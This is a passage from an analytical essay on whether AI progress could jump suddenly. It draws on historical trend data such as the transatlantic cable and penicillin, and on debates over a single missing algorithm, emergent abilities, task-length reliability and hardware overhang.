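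AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures the speed of a 140-character message, a somewhat arbitrary length. By this measure, the 1858 cable was 2,085 years ahead of the previous trend, and the better cable of 1866 produced a second jump of 1,335 years. The size of the jump depends heavily on message length. The Queen's message travelled over the 1858 cable at about six words an hour. At that rate, a 1,400-word message would have taken more than nine days, and Grace estimates that a ship would have been faster for messages longer than roughly that.

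Crossing an ocean is also a narrow test. It excludes technologies that worked only on land, such as chains of signaling towers, and AI Impacts expected this exclusion to make a jump more likely. For telecommunications as a whole, AI Impacts multiplied the amount of information a link could carry by the distance it covered. On that measure, it found no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015, a period that includes both cables.

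One person can affect when a jump happens without affecting its size. Cyrus Field led all five attempts to lay a transatlantic cable and kept raising money after failures discouraged others. Grace thinks he may have brought fast transatlantic communication forward by years. But the cable would have been far faster than ships whenever it arrived.

### Penicillin

AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) found no jump from penicillin, which is usually credited with the steep decline of syphilis in the 1940s. The largest departure from the trend in American syphilis deaths was a drop equal to five years of progress in about 1940, and in June 1942 there was still only enough American-made penicillin to treat ten people. Reported cases fell by about 80% over 15 years, but the biggest yearly change was equal to only four years of progress. The result for cases is weak because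 the data begin just three years before mass production of the drug.

Penicillin's advantage over the earlier treatment, a combination of arsenic and bismuth, was that nearly everyone could finish it. It took about eight days. The old treatment took about a year and could be seriously toxic, so perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough of it to be cured. Penicillin was not clearly better at curing people who took the full course. Doctors had reported cure rates above 90% with the old treatment, and about 85% of patients in an early group treated with penicillin tested negative after 11 months.

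If these figures are comparable, the share of patients who started treatment and ended up cured rose almost fourfold. That could be a jump, but AI Impacts did not have the data to test this measure. It tentatively guesses that there was no large jump even in the total burden of treatment on patients, because the arsenic drug Salvarsan had also been a huge improvement on mercury in 1910. The evidence that penicillin made no jump is convincing for deaths but much less certain for the burden of treatment.

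### Which measures jump most

Product features, such as the size of ships, jumped most often. AI Impacts distinguishes features, which are desirable but not the main purpose of the activity, from performance, which is closer to that purpose. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, including jumps that were not robust, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Eleven of the 16 contained a large jump, while none of the six trends in product performance did.

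One explanation is that people search hardest for improvements in the things they care about most, and there are usually plenty of small improvements to find. If so, a jump in AI's overall performance would be less likely, because many people are trying to improve it. AI Impacts also found no jump of ten years or more in its two AI cases, chess and image recognition.

This pattern deserves little weight, however, because the jumps are concentrated in a few related trends. Two trends in the size of warships and four in the height of buildings contain at least 37 of the 88 jumps, and the building trends largely record the same towers. Four of the ten events behind the large robust jumps came from the three trends in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The 38 trends therefore provide far fewer than 38 independent pieces of evidence.

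Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that someone should check. If the pattern is real, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect progress to stay faster than before, even without feedback. The great pyramids are one exception, since nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years afterwards.

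### From past jumps to a base rate

On average, each trend had about 0.001 large robust jumps a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in 20 years is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. Averaging only the trends that had such a jump doubles the rate and raises the chance to about 4%. Both averages give a trend with a few decades of data the same weight as one with several millennia. AI Impacts also pooled the years of all the trends and got a rate of about 0.02% a year, without specifying the size of jump. Thousands of early years with poor data lower that figure.

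A yearly rate gives the chance that a measure will jump in the next two decades, not the chance that AI will reach the human level by a jump. Large robust jumps made up only 1.4% of new data points in the average trend but 14% of its total progress, because each one adds so much progress. If AI eventually passes the human level, and that level is equally likely to lie anywhere along AI's progress, the chance that a jump carries AI past it is about 14%. The 2% is lower mainly because it includes long periods in which a trend made little progress of any kind.

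Both numbers apply to a single measure. If ten independent measures of AI each had a 2% chance of jumping, there would be an 18% chance that at least one did. Forecasters therefore need to decide in advance which measures count.

All of these rates come from trends that AI Impacts picked because they looked likely to jump. The group had collected around ninety suggestions, partly by asking the public and searching the internet for graphs with abrupt rises. It regards its figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends.

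Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher who had also searched for jumps in an earlier study, *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, tried to avoid this problem with a different sample. Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors had presumably not chosen them for their jumps, and judged each one mostly from its Wikipedia article. Nineteen seemed to have had a jump, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. Sempere called 12 of the jumps big (24% of the sample) and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' test for a large robust jump, which would be 4 of the 50, or 8%.

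To get a yearly rate, Sempere measured how long each technology with a big jump took to make one, counting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. The average, excluding printing, was 88 years, or roughly a 1% chance a year. Multiplying that by the chance that a technology jumps at all, rounded to 10%, gives 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' figure.

The match is less impressive than it looks. The guess of one third has some support, because AI Impacts had examined eight of the same technologies and found jumps in three, all large and robust. But eight is a very small sample, and Sempere already suspected big jumps in seven of them. Sempere also counted some inventions as jumps in themselves, such as the polymerase chain reaction (a method of copying DNA), which AI Impacts would probably exclude because they were the first of their kind. Sempere acknowledges that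 people interested in jumps may see them too readily when they have no numbers to check.

Other biases make jumps look rarer than they are. AI Impacts cannot call a jump robust if the earlier data are sparse, so it may have missed real ones from before good records began. The printing press may be one. The price of books fell sharply after its invention, but the older prices are too uncertain to establish a trend. The researchers also studied some trends over only short periods. Grace at first thought jumps were very rare because good examples were hard to find, but came to think they were more common after the group found many where it hadn't been looking for them.

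For AI, the definition may be a bigger problem than the sample, because it measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. A 100-year jump is easy to produce in a very slow trend but almost impossible in a fast one. If some measure of AI doubles every year, a 10-year jump requires an unexpected improvement of about a thousandfold, and a 100-year jump requires a factor of about 10³⁰. A sudden thirtyfold improvement might matter a great deal, but it would equal only about five years of progress, too little for AI Impacts to count as even a moderate jump. A low base rate for 100-year jumps is therefore weak evidence against smaller leaps in a field already moving quickly.

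## Could one missing component turn a weak system into a capable one?

Large jumps are rare across technologies, but AI could be an exception if the last missing component is an idea. If computers are already powerful enough to run HLMI but nobody knows how to program it, one final piece of software might turn a mediocre system into a very capable one within weeks, even with people doing all the research.

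### Effort and difficulty

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = effort applied / difficulty of improving.

Bostrom calls the effort put into improving a system "optimization power" and the difficulty of improving it "recalcitrance". Neither has agreed units, so the relation between them is only qualitative, but it distinguishes two sources of sudden progress, a rise in effort and a fall in difficulty. Feedback increases the effort because AI joins in the research. Without feedback, the effort comes from people, whose numbers and budgets usually grow over years, so barring a crash program, progress can leap only if improvement becomes much easier.

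Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, uses the relation between effort and difficulty in *Foom & Doom 1* to explain how his view differs from the AI 2027 scenario. In both accounts, the world changes radically within months. In AI 2027, the difficulty is high and rises steeply, but effort rises even more steeply as AI takes over the research. Byrnes expects the difficulty to be low once researchers find the right approach, so ordinary human effort would be enough.

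To see how far difficulty has to fall, suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and a normal year's improvement takes all of their time. If the next ten years' worth of improvement needs only 30 person-years of work, a team of 30 could finish it in a year. If the work could be divided perfectly, which it can't, all 1,000 could finish it in 11 days.

Difficulty here means effort per unit of improvement, so it can be very low for the last step even if that step took decades to find. Researchers may make little progress for years and then get nearly all of the improvement at once.

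New software can cause a sudden jump in capability only if developers already have the computing power it needs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme model in which better algorithms improve AI only up to a limit set by the available training compute. After a leap in the algorithms, capability stops at that limit until developers accumulate more compute. The model is about AI doing the research, but the limit would apply equally to an idea from a person.

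### Few steps left, or one part that completes the rest

MTAIR's *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes two ways the last software step could produce a jump in capability. There may be so few breakthroughs left that each accounts for a large part of the remaining progress. Or the last step may supply a missing component without which everything already built is of little use.

For the first route, MTAIR assumes that the remaining breakthroughs are about the same size, so the more there are, the less each one matters. It bases its bands on the history of AI. MTAIR tentatively counts three major paradigms so far: hand-coded knowledge, deep search (the method of classic chess programs) and deep learning. It guesses that there have been about ten times as many "decently-sized" breakthroughs within them.

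| Breakthroughs still needed for HLMI | New paradigms | Smaller breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 0–2 | 0–9 |
| Intermediate | 3–9 | 10–100 |
| Huge number | More than 10 | More than 100 |

These bands are provisional, because MTAIR leaves open how to define a fundamental breakthrough and how many would be needed to make a jump unlikely. It cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who listed four that were still missing: understanding language or common sense, learning cumulatively as human cultures do, discovering hierarchy, and managing one's own thinking. MTAIR suggests that each might be a series of breakthroughs by its own way of counting. Progress since then hasn't made the counting easier. Language models have improved greatly on the first item in Russell's list, and someone could credit that to one invention, to dozens, or mostly to more computing power.

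Experts still disagree about whether AI needs more breakthroughs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, divides recent AI history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). He expects another age of research from 2026 on. His view suggests that new ideas still matter, but it doesn't establish how many are needed.

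A jump requires the remaining breakthroughs to be both few and much larger than the earlier ones. MTAIR's lowest band for the number of remaining breakthroughs includes zero, the case in which today's deep learning reaches HLMI with minor improvements and somewhat more compute, so there is no last breakthrough to cause a jump. If one breakthrough remains, it covers all of the remaining distance, but that distance may be short. If thirty equal steps had brought AI to its present level and one more were needed, the last would be about 3% of the total distance.

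The second route doesn't require a large discovery. MTAIR's example is whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to think like the original. A project that is 99% complete presumably has far less than 99% of the brain's abilities. AI Impacts makes the same point with the example of half a word processor, which is useless for writing a letter.

The answer depends on how the components combine. Suppose a system has twenty components. If they contribute equally and their contributions add up, nineteen of them provide 95% of the final performance. If each one doubles performance, nineteen provide half. If the system can't run without all twenty, nineteen provide nothing, and adding the last one takes performance from zero to its final level, even if that component was the easiest to invent. Anyone arguing that one missing component could cause a jump therefore has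 to show that AI's components combine in something like the last way. Whole brain emulation is an unusually favorable case for that argument.

### One simple algorithm

The best-known reason to expect a large last step is that intelligence may rest on one simple algorithm. In AI Impacts' account of this argument, people can discover a simple technology in a few steps, perhaps one, so each step brings huge progress if the technology is also extremely valuable. Evolution seems to have found human intelligence fairly quickly, which suggests that intelligence is simple. Some people also find it plausible that a wide range of intellectual work requires little beyond the mental moves needed to play Go.

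Byrnes bases a version of this argument on the cortex, the outer part of the brain. He considers it a more or less uniform learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units. Humans invented farming, science and rockets without any change to this brain design. Nobody yet knows how the cortex works, so Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

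AI Impacts thought the argument was weak because people have invented many simple things, but jumps have been rare. To be convinced, it would want a strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

The argument also depends on the algorithm still being undiscovered. If deep learning is already that algorithm, the remaining work is mostly running it on more hardware and adjusting it. A reader commenting on *Foom & Doom 1* quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who wrote that "ML [machine learning] models have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". If Millidge is right, much of the leap that Byrnes expects has already happened, spread over more than a decade.

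### Hanson on content and lumpiness

Robin Hanson has long argued that AI needs a great deal of accumulated knowledge and many specialized skills, and that no single insight can replace them. He debated this, mostly in 2008, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects an abrupt takeoff; their exchanges are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he explained that he thinks the key to intelligence is having many tools that are not fully general. He expects intelligence to improve as organisms and industries do, through many small changes. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), he adds that systems with a much larger scope will need much more internal structure than today's.

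In 2008, Hanson wrote sympathetically about Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts about the world. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had concluded that programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. A comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that Hanson's view implied deep learning could not work, because that view called for custom engineering for each skill. Deep learning does work, and one general training procedure now produces systems that can translate, write software and answer legal questions without a separately written module for each.

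Content has nevertheless mattered a great deal, though developers collect it instead of writing it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han compared improvements in the design of language models since GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with improvements in the text used to train them. GPT-2 learned mostly from about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, public collections drew on scrapes of the whole internet and used trained classifiers to select the text most likely to improve a model. Their result, on what they call a naive reading, is that better data accounted for most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. Millidge had already argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that it is misleading to call all progress that compute does not explain "algorithmic progress".

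This only partly supports Hanson's conclusion that progress will be gradual. Collecting and filtering all that text took years, but a better algorithm could now learn from it immediately. Gathering content would delay a new system only if it needed content that nobody had already gathered. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers one such possibility, that AI would need millions of recorded examples of people doing every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought doubts that this or other data shortages would stop an intelligence explosion, but expects them to slow one down.

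Hanson also proposed a statistical test in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (2018), where he called research "lumpy" if it arrives in a few large packages instead of many small ones. He cited a paper in *Science* which found that the spread of citations among papers follows the same curve in most fields, once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. Hanson reasoned that a field with unusually large breakthroughs should have unusually concentrated citations, and predicted that recent machine learning would look much like other fields. He did not report the machine learning figures needed to check this prediction.

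Even a confirmed prediction would be weak evidence. Hanson noted that citations might depend on how a paper ranks within its field, in which case the curve would look the same however large the top discoveries were. Papers also attract citations partly because they already have many. And ordinary lumpiness doesn't rule out an occasional enormous discovery, which Hanson accepts nuclear weapons were.

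Hanson uses the same reasoning to discount single events. Yudkowsky had pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that discarded all human knowledge of Go and played better as a result. Hanson replied that one big earthquake shouldn't much change estimates of how earthquakes vary in size, though two big ones in a row would be stronger evidence.

### A few innovations or many?

Researchers can check more directly how lumpy AI research has been by asking which innovations produced its gains. Older evidence points to many small ones. Katja Grace's 2013 study of algorithms for chess, Go, physics simulations and several kinds of mathematical problem found mostly incremental improvements, "forming a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years", as Hernandez and Brown quote her in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020).

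Language models look different. An earlier study estimated that the computation needed to train them to a given level of performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain by retraining small models with particular innovations removed. Most of the innovations made less than a twofold difference. Together they reduced the computation needed only 7.9-fold, although multiplying their separate effects would have predicted a 21.7-fold reduction.

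Most of the missing gain seems to come from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, a change that matters more at larger scales. The Transformer was introduced in 2017 and underlies today's language models. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several sizes. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a more demanding level. They extrapolated to the scale of a typical notable model in 2023, which was far smaller than the largest training runs, and attributed a 352-fold gain to the switch, out of the 3,360-fold total they could account for. That is 72% of the progress, measured in orders of magnitude. Including a 2022 correction to how developers divide computation between larger models and more data brings the share to 88%.

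This contradicts MTAIR's assumption that breakthroughs are of similar size. It is weaker support than it first appears for the idea that one component can matter more than all the rest, because the Transformer's advantage grew gradually as developers used more compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so that initial gain was worth roughly three years of growth in compute. This was a big step, but well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate jump.

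The growing advantage also distorts estimates of how steadily algorithms improve. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes imagines that developers switch to the Transformer in 2018, then train ever larger models until 2025 without improving the algorithm. If the Transformer's advantage is ten times larger at the later scale, the usual method would count a further tenfold algorithmic improvement over those seven years, so a smooth trend can conceal a single discovery. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that much of the measured gain may come from scaling up a few such changes, and much of the rest from better data.

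Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that an innovation helpful only at large scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment, or even make a small model worse. Researchers might overlook it for years, and whoever first tried it at full scale could then get a larger improvement than anyone had predicted from smaller tests.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate far beyond their own experiments, in which the largest model had only 29 million parameters. Better settings for the LSTM might narrow its gap with the Transformer, because people have spent far more time learning to scale Transformers. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out training by trial and error and models that reason at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models helped about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute.

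### A slightly worse version first

Paul Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would transform the world almost as much. The better AI would then add comparatively little to a world that had already changed. This argument for gradual progress does not depend on how many innovations there are.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this question. Yudkowsky accepts that there will be precursors but says it doesn't follow that they will have a significant impact. He argues that a program with 19 of 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the final program's ability. He cites AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, which added little to existing AI technology but still broke the trend in Go performance. He also notes that the Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew a fifth as fast as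 their final plane. Finally, he asks for an example of a digital currency that, a year before Bitcoin, had all but one of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

The airplane and Bitcoin are good examples of a new ability appearing abruptly, but weaker examples of a sudden impact. The Wrights' airplane was much worse than later ones, and airplanes took many years to change how people traveled. Hardly anyone used Bitcoin at first. In both cases the missing component completed a system that barely worked, which then improved gradually over a long period. A jump straight to HLMI would require the completed system to be very good from the beginning.

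Christiano also expects useful intermediate versions because people trying to build useful AI will look for designs that are worth something before they are finished. Yudkowsky objects that this assumes a particular relation between technology and impact and treats it as the default. He is right that nobody has derived the relation. But the investigations of past technologies found that gradual improvement was more common, so those who expect AI to be an exception need to explain why it would be. Byrnes gives the most detailed explanation.

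### Byrnes's brain-like AI

Byrnes does not think large language models (LLMs) will ever reach superintelligence. He expects a different approach, closer to how the brain learns, to take over. He thinks superintelligence will follow within two years of that approach's first clearly impressive result, and possibly within the same week if a single training run achieves both. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a system to human level, using a thousandth of the computation used to train LLMs in 2022.

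Byrnes thinks most of the work on a brain-like system would come before it impressed anyone. LLMs quickly become useful by imitating human text, but he thinks imitation has a natural limit near what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself from the start. He compares it to AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any person then takes very little more.

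The obvious objection is that companies spending billions on AI would already have found such a powerful approach. Byrnes concedes that valuable breakthroughs rarely come many years after they were first possible, but he cites wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions, and the cortex as proof that there is still something to find. However, the cortex proves only that the algorithm exists, and someone could find a poor version of it first.

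An early version of the new approach would probably be very inefficient. A company with a large data center could run it while it still needed, say, a thousand times as much computation as a gaming card can supply. Other people would then see the approach working before anyone could build a superintelligence that runs on a gaming card. Developers could also combine the unfinished approach with LLMs and get some of the benefit early. The amount of warning depends mainly on how long it takes to make the approach a thousand times more efficient.

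Byrnes answers that something would have to hold progress back for years after the new approach becomes impressive, and he can't see what it would be. One candidate is a series of further discoveries, each difficult and each useful by itself. Evolution built the brain in small steps that each had to be useful, so a partial copy might be useful too, but engineers might not add the parts in the same order. A copy of a modern steam engine, built piece by piece, may not run until the last piece is in, even though cruder engines ran long before it. Byrnes also expects about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers to help researchers fill in the details quickly once they understand the outline.

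Byrnes now regards the history of LLMs as modest support for his view. The question is whether researchers quickly get close to the best an approach can do or need thousands of person-years to find a long series of improvements. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have made training perhaps ten times as efficient. As a check, he uses a small modern model that matches GPT-2 but cost $73 in computing to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. He tentatively splits this 600-fold fall into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering for particular hardware and 8-fold from better data.

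If that is right, a new approach might need few further algorithmic improvements. But LLMs still took years to reach their current capabilities because developers had to build data centers and gather data. Byrnes says that brain-like AI would need little of either, and his conclusion depends heavily on this. If brain-like AI needed as much compute as LLMs do, building data centers would slow its progress even if the algorithm were already finished.

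Byrnes's short interval also depends partly on when he starts measuring it. He counts the new approach as relevant once it can do meaningful intellectual work that LLMs cannot. The better LLMs become, the more capable the new approach has to be to pass that test, and the less it then has to improve to reach superintelligence. The approach itself could still go from obscurity to superintelligence very quickly, but everyone else would see a jump from the best LLMs of the day, which would be smaller the longer LLMs had kept improving.

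## Could more computing power produce a jump?

More computing power could produce a jump in two situations. In the first, developers already know how to build HLMI but their computers are too weak, so HLMI arrives once the hardware is powerful enough. In the second, called a hardware overhang, the software comes last, when there is already far more hardware than one copy needs. In practice the situations overlap, because better software reduces the hardware HLMI needs, and researchers can often use more hardware in place of a cleverer idea.

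*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* asks whether, if hardware is the last thing needed for HLMI, a system with slightly too little computing power would be nearly as capable as HLMI. MTAIR suspects the answer depends on the type of HLMI, and its model gives each type a fixed probability. Language models provide the most evidence, because people have trained them at many sizes.

### Abilities that appear suddenly with scale

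As developers increase the training compute of language models, the models' average error in predicting text, called the loss, falls smoothly, but particular abilities do not always improve so smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of short sums, the scores of different versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations. The scores of Google's LaMDA rose at about 10²³.

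In another test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, later did better than chance without a major change in design, so the problem was too little compute.

Some sudden gains come from how people score the test. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right independently with the same probability. Raising that probability from 50% to 90% raises the chance of a completely correct answer from 3% to 59%. A test that gives no credit for partly correct answers shows almost no progress and then a leap. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offered this kind of explanation for emergent abilities in general. *Emergence* (2025)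 quotes its conclusion that other measures produce "smooth, continuous predictable changes in model performance".

Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility. On six of their tasks, the models' loss on the correct answers was falling while their scores were still near chance. But they also found sudden gains on classification tasks, where a model picks a category rather than writing a long answer that could be partly right.

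Later experiments found jumps that a better measure does not remove. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times, changing only random details such as the starting values. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, depending on whether the models had learned a general method. The clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error.

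As the models got larger, the share of training runs that succeeded rose gradually. Developers of large models can't afford hundreds of runs at each size, so they may see a leap when an unlucky run is followed by a lucky run of a larger model. But part of the change was abrupt, since no model below a minimum size succeeded and some just above it did very well.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found jumps within single training runs. They studied models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained from ten random starting points. The probability of a correct answer on a simple repetition task stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved version of the model and the next. Larger models learned the task earlier on average and more reliably. The jump came when the model learned certain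 attention patterns, which determine the earlier words it uses to predict the next one. Copying those patterns into the previous saved version recovered most of the ability, so that version had been limited by a small missing component.

These jumps are real, but they occurred in narrow skills and mostly in very small models. HLMI would need many skills. If a system learns them at different times, its overall ability can still rise smoothly, unless it learns one skill late and most of the others depend on it.

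Sudden gains are also hard to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. The other 61% also includes tasks on which scores were noisy, showed no trend or got worse, so it overstates how often jumps occur. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that carefully chosen measures reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it.

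Forecasts of model performance are getting better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a method that uses the early part of a training run to predict the model's later accuracy on 66 tasks. Its average error was 1.99%, 44% lower than that of a widely used method, though a low average can include a few large errors. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes work in which researchers give small models extra training on a task, so that the ability appears at a smaller scale, and use the shift to estimate when it would appear without the extra training.

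*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tries to predict when an ability will arrive in a particular run. Its method gave no false alarms in 18 runs where the researchers had blocked the ability from developing, but with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 15%.

### From 99% to 99.9% accuracy

Even a smooth and predictable improvement can have a large effect on long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a system that gets each step of a task right with probability *p*. If errors are independent and a single one ruins the task, the system completes *H* steps with probability *p*ᴴ. Setting this equal to a required success rate *s* gives

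*H* = ln(*s*)/ln(*p*).

For a 50% success rate, *H* is about 69 steps when *p* is 99% and about 693 when *p* is 99.9%. Accuracy has risen by less than one percentage point, but the error rate has fallen from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. When errors are rare, *H* is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a tenfold cut in errors makes the task about ten times longer. The effect on a task of fixed length depends on what that length is:

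| Steps in the task | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.7% | Success at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% | 91% | 97% |
| 300 | 5% | 41% | 74% |
| 3,000 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 5% |

For a company whose jobs all take 300 steps, the system would go from nearly useless to fairly reliable. The gain would be more gradual for a company whose jobs vary in length, because different jobs would become possible at different times.

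Whether this counts as a jump depends on how long the improvement takes. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the length of tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling every 207 days. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes just under two years. If errors per step fall tenfold over that period, task length stays on trend, although accuracy per step hardly seems to change. A jump would require errors to fall much faster than before.

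The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose instead that a system misunderstands 1% of tasks, gets every step of those wrong, and makes no errors on the rest. Its accuracy per step is again 99%, but it completes 99% of tasks however long they are. Raising its accuracy per step to 99.9% raises the share of tasks it completes to 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy produces only a small gain in tasks completed.

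A system can also complete longer tasks by correcting more of its errors. If it makes an error in 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten, its uncorrected error rate is 0.1%, and it can complete 693 steps half the time. If it learned to repair 99 out of 100, it could complete about 6,930 steps half the time, while still making an error in 1% of steps.

Real models can do better or worse than the simple formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with assigned numbers and asked them to keep a running total as more words came in. The best model they tested without a reasoning stage was nearly perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Models made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. Making the models larger did not help, but models trained to reason at length before answering did not have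 this problem.

A model can also make more mistakes on the same steps when they are part of a longer task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested a model on chains of 24 and 48 calculations in which the first 24 were identical. The model got the first 24 right in 697 of 800 attempts when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when they were the first half of the 48. Most of the difference seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A model's accuracy on short tasks can therefore overstate its accuracy on long ones.

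Researchers also disagree about whether METR's results show that an AI's risk of failure changes during a task. Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that AI has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in human time. If so, the tasks it can complete 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it can complete half the time. METR found that they were only a sixth to a quarter as long. Ord abandoned the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the risk of failure falls as a task continues. Zhao objects that METR's curves can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same curve.

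This disagreement greatly affects how large a jump could be. If each task has a constant risk, cutting every risk tenfold makes the achievable length ten times longer. In Hamilton's fit, the accumulated risk grows roughly as length to the power 0.6. If risk grows that way within each task, the same cut makes the achievable length 10^(1/0.6), or about 46, times longer. Estimates for highly reliable work are even less certain. Ord notes that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give estimates that differ twentyfold for the length of task AI can complete 99% of the time.

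### When software arrives last

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg described a hardware overhang in a 2010 paper, *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity*. The longer the software takes, the cheaper hardware becomes, so a late breakthrough could produce a larger and more sudden supply of AI than an early one.

Davidson's 2023 assumptions show how large the supply could be. Davidson's median guess was that training a system able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10³⁶ operations with the algorithms of 2020. Running one copy would take 10¹⁶ operations a second. Hardware that could finish the training in 10⁷ seconds, a little under four months, would do 10²⁹ operations a second. Once the training ended, it could run

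10²⁹/10¹⁶ = 10¹³ copies,

or 10 trillion. That is more than a thousand for every person alive, each about as capable as a human professional.

The number of AI copies that the training hardware could run depends on how much more computation training takes than running. Davidson also tried a lower set of estimates, with a median of about 10³¹ operations for training. With the same training time and the same computation to run each copy, the hardware could run 100 million copies. If training took 10²⁸ operations, it could run 100,000, and Davidson warns that with less training computation than this, there might be too few copies to speed up AI research much.

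The gap is much smaller for language models of the current type. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and producing a token takes about two per parameter. Suppose a company trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 10⁷ seconds. In the same time, the same hardware could produce about 45 trillion tokens, or 4.5 million a second. That is enough to run 90,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each, whatever the size of the model.

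There might be fewer copies, because hardware usually works less efficiently when producing text than when training. There might also be more, because extra training by trial and error uses computation without increasing the amount needed to run each copy. But 90,000 copies is about a hundred-millionth of Davidson's figure, so the idea that trillions of systems could suddenly appear depends on HLMI needing an extraordinary amount of computation to train compared with the amount needed to run it.

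Developers could also use much of the spare hardware before HLMI arrives. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. With enough hardware to run trillions of copies, developers could use much more computation on each task with a weaker system. Davidson estimates that this could reduce the size of the training run needed to automate all cognitive tasks by a factor of 10 to 1,000, possibly more. Full automation would then come sooner and with less of the hardware still idle.

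### Do copies only replace slightly worse copies?

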